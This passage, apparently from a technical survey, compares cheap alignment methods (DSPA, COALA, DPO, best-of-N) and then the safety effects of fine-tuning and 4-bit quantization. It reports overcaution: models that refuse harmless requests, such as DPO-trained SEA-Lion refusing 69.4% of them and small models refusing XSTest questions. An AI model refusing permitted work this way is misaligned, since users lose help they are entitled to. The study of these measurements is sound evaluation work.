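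| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 / 21.1% | 4.82 / 21.3% | 4.10 / 16.5% | 5.02 / 20.0% | 5.05 / 17.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.12 / 13.5% | 4.69 / 18.2% | 4.34 / 16.8% | 4.86 / 17.8% | 5.52 / 24.6% |

With 250 pairs, DSPA kept most of its MT-Bench gain on the two larger models. This is its most useful result, because a group could collect that many human comparisons for a few hundred dollars. Wedgwood and colleagues report that scores stay stable down to 100 pairs, but they tested this only on the 2-billion-parameter model. That model was hardly better with 250 pairs than at the start, so it had little gain left to lose.

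With the full dataset, DPO was far better on Qwen3 8B and about equal on MT-Bench for the Gemma models. The DPO runs had little tuning, and their learning rate of 0.000005 was more than twelve times the best value for chat in Mahadik and colleagues' runs on Qwen3 8B. On Gemma 2 9B, adding written instructions to the prompt gave the highest AlpacaEval score, 22.5%.

DSPA mostly changes style. When GPT-5-mini sorted the 50 features that DSPA suppresses most, 34 concerned the flow of conversation and only one was directly about safety. Among 50 random features, 15 concerned the flow of conversation. This fits the evidence from URIAL that much of alignment is a matter of tone, and it makes the reliance on language-model judges more worrying, because they are also sensitive to tone. The team did not test DSPA with human raters or on safety benchmarks.

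Calculating A for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma took 46 minutes and 33.1 GB of memory on one H200 card. The 140.8 GB listed beside it is for RAHF, a different method with two stages of fine-tuning. The paper gives no memory figure for DPO. On Qwen3 8B, DPO took nearly 12 hours on four L40S cards, or roughly 48 GPU-hours, while DSPA took about 0.8 hours on one.

These costs exclude the autoencoders, which are expensive to make and exist for only some model families. The autoencoders were also fine-tuned on HH-RLHF. On a cheaper version of MT-Bench, the public autoencoders worked as well on average as the fine-tuned ones for the small Gemma model, but lowered the larger model's score from 3.48 to 3.04.

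### COALA: a scoring head on a frozen model

Feng and Pilanci (2026) present COALA in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* as a way to align models with as little as 17.6% of DPO's computation. COALA leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small two-layer network, or head, on the numbers from the model's last layer (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B) to tell chosen answers from rejected ones.

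The training problem is convex, so any minimum the optimizer finds is the best possible for this head. Feng and Pilanci first train both layers of the head, then freeze the first and adjust the second by logistic regression. This removes most of the tuning that DPO needs. But the guarantee covers only the head, and a perfectly trained head can still classify answers poorly. On UltraFeedback, the head for Llama 3.1 8B classified 57.7% of examples correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

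A head that scores text can't produce answers by itself, so the evaluated answers came from guided sampling. At every fifth token, the frozen model proposes five next tokens. The software adds each one to the text so far, runs the model again, and has the head score the result. It then raises the probabilities of the higher-scoring candidates and samples one. COALA users have to keep running the head and this procedure, because without them the model writes exactly as before.

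Feng and Pilanci compared COALA with DPO and SFT on three datasets. One, EduFeedback, consists of synthetic conversations between a student and a tutor. The chosen answer is the tutor's reply to the question and the rejected one is the tutor's next reply, so the pairs reward directness and contain no one's stated preference. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, tutoring | Film reviews | UltraFeedback | MT-Bench, tutoring | Film reviews | UltraFeedback |
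|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.9% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 7.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| DPO | 40.7% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 7.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| COALA | 40.9% | 27.6% | 20.6% | 8.0 | 3.5 | 6.1 |

The AlpacaEval figures are a custom win rate against GPT-4 that excludes ties, so they aren't comparable with published ones. Feng and Pilanci describe averaging each setting over twenty questions per judge. If that applies here, a win rate of 40% has a standard error of about 11 points, which is larger than any gap between COALA and DPO. On the tutoring data, COALA's AlpacaEval win rate is nearly four times the SFT model's, but their MT-Bench scores are almost the same.

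DPO may also have been at a disadvantage. The settings listed for the competing methods include a learning rate of 0.0002, forty times the rate in the LoRA run on Llama 3.1 8B discussed earlier. If DPO used that rate, the rate could explain why DPO scored below SFT on MT-Bench for two of the three datasets.

The human study is better evidence, because few projects of this size ask people to judge the answers. In a double-blind survey, 107 students and technology workers compared outputs from four versions of Llama 3.1 8B and picked the most helpful answer to a study question or the most positive film review.

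| Task | COALA | DPO | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study questions | 39.1% ± 9.2 | 28.8% ± 8.6 | 15.5% ± 6.8 | 16.6% ± 7.1 |
| Film reviews | 42.7% ± 9.4 | 24.8% ± 8.2 | 20.1% ± 7.6 | 12.4% ± 6.2 |

People preferred COALA to SFT on both tasks. Its lead over DPO is clear for film reviews, but for study questions the intervals overlap. The intervals are calculated as if each task had 107 independent votes. They don't account for the choice of questions, even though there were only 25 per task and results varied widely between them. For example, COALA won 65.4% of votes on what a sonata is, but lost to DPO on the question about the most valuable work of art. The study supports COALA as a way to make short answers more direct or more positive. It didn't test long conversations, and picking the most positive review is a narrow kind of preference.

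DPO also ran on one GPU in these experiments, a 40 GB A100, while COALA used a 24 GB consumer card. COALA's saving in computation is plausible, but the published totals are too small to cover a whole training run. For Llama 3.1 8B, COALA's total of 1,805 trillion operations is enough to process only about two tokens per training pair.

### When a training run becomes cheaper

Training costs a fixed amount, while best-of-N costs more with every request. To find where the two meet, assume the following:

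- The language model and the reward model have 8 billion parameters each, and the group downloads the reward model ready-made.
- A prompt has 200 tokens and an answer has 300.
- The alternative is one run of full DPO on 64,000 pairs, and both methods give equally good answers.

Wedgwood and colleagues count 2 operations per parameter for running a model on a token and 6 for training on it. DPO also runs the reference model, which brings the total to 8 per token. With 1,000 tokens per pair, the DPO run takes as much computation as running the model on 256 million tokens.

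Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers, or 4,500 tokens, and the reward model processes 16 prompts with answers, or 8,000 tokens. That makes 12,500 extra tokens per request, so DPO uses less compute overall after about 20,500 requests. A research group with 100 requests a day would take almost seven months to reach that number, and a public service with 10,000 a day would take two days. The table shows the same calculation for the other methods, after subtracting the compute each uses for its own preparation.

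| Method | Extra tokens per request | Requests before DPO is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 12,500 | 20,500 |
| URIAL prompt, processed anew each time | 1,000 | 256,000 |
| COALA | 240 | 880,000 |
| DSPA | the equivalent of fewer than 10 | more than 17 million |

The best-of-16 figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the group needs nine DPO runs to find good settings, the figure rises to 184,000 requests. If the group has to train its own reward model on the same pairs, the figure falls to about 5,000. Operation counts are only a rough guide to time. On a card that serves one user, writing 16 answers at once takes little longer than writing one because a single answer leaves most of the card idle, but a busy server doesn't have that spare capacity.

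Memory can rule out best-of-N regardless of the number of requests. A generator and a reward model with 8 billion parameters each take up 32 GB together at 16 bits, so a 24 GB card needs a smaller reward model or compressed weights.

A group that is unsure how many requests to expect can start with best-of-16 and save the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for each request. If demand grows, it can use these pairs of the model's own answers as preference data for DPO.

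## Safety on a small budget: the Singlish study and the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Most of the scores so far measure how helpful answers are, and few of the tests contain requests that a model should decline. A group can therefore raise its win rate without noticing that its model has become easier to misuse. Measuring safety requires at least two rates, how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The second is needed because a useless model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first.

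### Aligning a model for Singlish

Singlish is an English creole from Singapore with words and grammar from Malay, Tamil and several varieties of Chinese. Its online slang changes quickly, and most safety training uses standard English. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Singapore government's technology agency, tried to make a model less toxic in Singlish. They started with SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model without explicit safety training, adapted from Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages.

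The researchers took posts from a Singaporean web forum and from Reddit, some harmless and some very toxic. They used 21 templates to turn the posts into requests, such as an instruction to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. For toxic posts, SEA-Lion's own reply was the bad answer, and GPT-4o wrote a refusal as the good one. For harmless posts, SEA-Lion's reply was the good answer and there was no bad one.

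Only the toxic requests had pairs, so DPO could train only on those, while KTO, which doesn't need pairs, could also use the harmless ones. The team trained rank-128 LoRA adapters and tested them on 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless requests, using automatic classifiers to detect toxic replies and refusals. The last column comes from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups in standard English.

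| Training | Toxic replies to toxic requests | Refusals of toxic requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Toxic replies, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
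| SFT, then KTO on toxic requests only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 4.5% |

DPO did well on toxicity but made the model refuse 69.4% of harmless requests, because a refusal was the preferred answer in every training pair. KTO had a similar problem when trained only on toxic requests, so its advantage comes mainly from the harmless examples, not from its loss. DPO might do as well as KTO if its training data included pairs in which a needless refusal of a harmless request is the rejected answer. Such refusals are easy to generate, but the team did not try this.

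The toxicity rate fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The abstract reports a 99% reduction, but that figure matches the refusal rate. Some replies still counted as toxic may be misclassified. After SFT and KTO, the shares of refusals and toxic replies add up to 108.3%, so the classifiers must have put at least 8.3% of replies in both groups, perhaps because some refusals repeat offensive words. Differences of one or two percentage points between methods therefore mean little.

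The 1.0% rate of needless refusals probably understates how often they would occur in everyday use. The team dropped ten of the 21 templates from the harmless requests because those templates often drew toxic replies even with harmless posts. In training, the good answer to a request using one of those ten templates was always a refusal. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the model treats a harmless request that uses one of them.

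On six general benchmarks, the overall score after SFT and KTO was 2.9% lower than SEA-Lion's, which Lim and colleagues call negligible. Nearly all of the loss was on IFEval, which measures instruction-following. That score fell from 78.7 to 71.5, a drop large enough to matter for an assistant, while the other five changed by less than two points. KTO without SFT raised IFEval slightly, to 79.9. Lim and colleagues report no general scores for DPO and no rate of needless refusals in standard English.

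### OPT-350M on a Colab GPU

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, had far fewer resources. Pant trained OPT-350M, a Meta model with 350 million parameters, on a GPU from Google Colab, an online service with a free tier. Pant ran SFT for two passes over the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, but ran DPO for only one pass, with LoRA, because memory and computing time were limited. A public reward model then scored the answers to 50 requests containing violent words and 50 ordinary ones, and Pant set cutoffs for "harmless" and "helpful".

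| OPT-350M | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

With 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven points. The gain in helpfulness is clear, but the differences in harmlessness could all be due to chance. Pant concludes that SFT followed by DPO did best on every metric, although SFT alone scored higher on harmlessness. The combined model also had the lowest average reward of the four models on the violent requests, −3.68 compared with −3.60 for the base model.

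Pant blames the short DPO run and the noisy data. In many pairs, the chosen answer is about as harmful as the rejected one, which gives DPO little to learn from. The measurement is also doubtful, because the reward model gives low scores to empty or irrelevant answers, so the test can count them as harmful.

A Brazilian group had more trouble with DPO. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report three failed attempts to stop two generations of a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model separated good answers from bad ones perfectly on the training metric, but the text it generated did not change. SFT on dedicated safety examples then worked. On 218 test requests, the lower end of the 95% interval for the final model's safety score was 94.1%. SFT also accounted for most of the improvement in the Singlish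 study, so a small group that wants its model to refuse harmful requests should probably start with SFT.

### Safety lost to harmless training data

Many groups start from a released chat model that already refuses harmful requests, then fine-tune it on their own data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data. Three of the datasets contained general or programming instructions. The other two, GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions, contained tasks with fixed answers. Each run used 1,600 examples. The researchers used a judge model to measure how often each version complied with 288 harmful requests. The compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

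| Model | Before | LoRA, task data | LoRA, instruction data | Full fine-tuning, instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 21.9–28.1% | 46.2–91.7% | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 0.3–1.0% | 13.2–21.9% | – |

LoRA damaged safety less than full fine-tuning on both models where the team tried both methods, but the damage was still large. The team gave LoRA a learning rate ten times higher, which is appropriate for the method, but applied adapters only to the attention layers, so LoRA may also have learned less from the new data. *SC-LoRA* (2025) likewise found a smaller loss of safety with LoRA when Llama 2 7B Chat was trained to summarize conversations.

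After fine-tuning, the models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity, and it still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Fine-tuning changed the model's state just before it began to answer, which fits the evidence from URIAL that alignment mostly affects how answers begin.

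A group can't rely on task data being safe, even though it looks safe in the table. Training on GSM8K made another model, OLMo 2 13B, 23 to 35 points more compliant. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K even for Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly changed in the larger study. Even runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended 5 points apart, and in one case 26.

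### Damage that an English test misses

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model with LoRA on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They tested it on 291 harmful requests in each language and used a safety classifier to flag unsafe answers. The share of Korean answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while the English share did not detectably change. The Korean share rose about as much when the training data contained no Korean.

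The classifier overstated the damage. It measured a rise of 14.1 points on one run, but three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written each answer, found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. One of the researchers, reading smaller samples, did not detect a rise. Cao and colleagues relied on judge models alone, so their figures may also be somewhat high, but a jump from 0.7% to at least 34% is too large for such overstatement to explain.

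Fine-tuning can even improve measured safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained Qwen3 4B with LoRA on GSM8K, and the share of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Training on multiple-choice science questions appeared to raise the share to 48.7%, but models trained on that data often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

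### Cheap remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that about 5% of such examples is often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed in 47 refusals written by the original model, each repeated five times. This reduced the Korean damage more than SafeGrad, a method that adjusts each training step to conflict less with those refusals, but it increased needless refusals. SafeGrad cut the Korean rise from 12.7 points to 4.4 without a detectable increase in needless refusals in English.

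Models can refuse many harmless prompts when safety examples dominate their training. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on harmful prompts refused 44% to 55% of plain harmless ones. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks lowered this to 14% to 19%, but raised the success rate of jailbreaks from about 1% to between 3.4% and 6.8%. Menezes and colleagues varied the share of general data in their safety training from 10% to 60% and found the best balance at 40% to 50%.

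More safety data isn't always better. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that a small, well-chosen set works best, and that larger sets increase needless refusals more than they improve safety. In *DataRx* (2026), increasing the share of one safety dataset sometimes made harmful answers more common. The wording of the examples matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on reasons for declining, without a stock refusal, wrongly refused fewer requests. This held with anywhere from 256 to 2,048 examples.

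Another remedy keeps the model close to its aligned starting point. SafeLoRA compares the weights of the pretrained and aligned versions to find the changes that alignment made. Where a new adapter departs too far from these, it projects the adapter back onto them. This takes no extra data or training, but the results vary. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report these for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful answers | Science accuracy | Harmful answers |
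|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate setting | 67.8% | 3.2% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| SafeLoRA, safest setting | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 3.3% |

On GSM8K, SafeLoRA's most accurate setting halved the rate of harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while its safest setting lowered accuracy by nearly 19 points and was only slightly safer. On science questions, SafeLoRA reduced accuracy and barely improved safety, so a group that uses it needs to measure both.

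Safety training can also come last, so that no later stage undoes it. Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax, but *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* largely avoided this loss by using adapters.

### Compression to 4 bits after alignment

To run a model on a laptop or phone, developers usually round its weights to about 4 bits each, a step called quantization. The rounded copy may not refuse the same requests as the original. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), earlier studies disagree about this, and smaller models vary more.

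Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven were 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods that use sample text to guide how the model's weights are rounded. In seven of the 11, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points from the original model's, although measures of text quality stayed level or improved. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for laptops, changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points, but one of its six copies still failed the study's wider safety checks. Similarly, in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the model that best kept its accuracy on one medical exam had the largest drop in refusals.

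Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters 400 jailbreak prompts each. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, while two Qwen models showed no significant change. The compressed Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in a similar style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

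Kaya then added random errors to the weights, of the same size as the rounding errors. On average these had almost no effect, so the shift came from the particular pattern of rounding. That may explain why the refusal rate of one AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B fell 22.7 points in Kadadekar's study, while another AWQ copy showed no significant change in Kaya's, though the two studies also used different prompts. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit copy changed significantly. A group that needs 4 bits should test the exact file it plans to release.

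### Needless refusals and confident errors

Small released models already refuse too many safe questions. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, Kaya's three models fully or partly refused 17% to 26% before any compression. The questions are chosen to be tricky, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. The figures still give a group a baseline, since a new model that refuses 20% of XSTest may be no worse than the one it came from.

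There is much less evidence on false statements. Menezes and colleagues asked an early version of their model four factual questions and instructed it to express uncertainty if it was unsure, but it never did. When asked about Brazil's last president, it changed its answer from Fernando Collor to Getúlio Vargas, who died in 1954. In three of the four cases, the model gave its new words a lower average probability, but the text showed no sign of this. Four questions are weak evidence, and the test came before safety training. Still, neither Pant nor Lim and colleagues tested whether their models express uncertainty, and a safety classifier will not flag a false statement that is polite and harmless.

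### Tests a small group can afford

A basic before-and-after test needs about 300 harmful requests and XSTest's 250 safe ones. One GPU can generate the answers in minutes. Much smaller tests are nearly useless because they are so imprecise. The first Manacá model was tested on only 16 safety questions, so a single answer moved its score by six percentage points. With 200 questions, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A group should also add requests in every language its users speak and about 50 factual questions from its own field. It should count wrong answers to the factual questions separately from answers that admit uncertainty.

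The test should use the final checkpoint, in the format and with the prompt template that users will get. Outside its usual template, the Manacá model answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photograph. The group should also count missing scores. On two of six safety questions, Menezes and colleagues' judge refused to grade any answer, which had shrunk the test in earlier reports with no indication that scores were missing.

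Cao and colleagues' classifier can rank many candidate checkpoints without generating any answers. Within each model, its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.93 with the loss of refusals. It can't predict how often a model will comply, so the shortlisted checkpoints still need a full test.

Human reviewers don't have to read every answer. One of the Korean readers compared answers to 225 prompts from before and after fine-tuning, and marked 17 more answers as unsafe after fine-tuning than before. Of that increase, 16 came from the 53 prompts on which the automatic classifier had changed its verdict. At a dollar per answer, having someone judge both answers to those 53 prompts would cost about $106.
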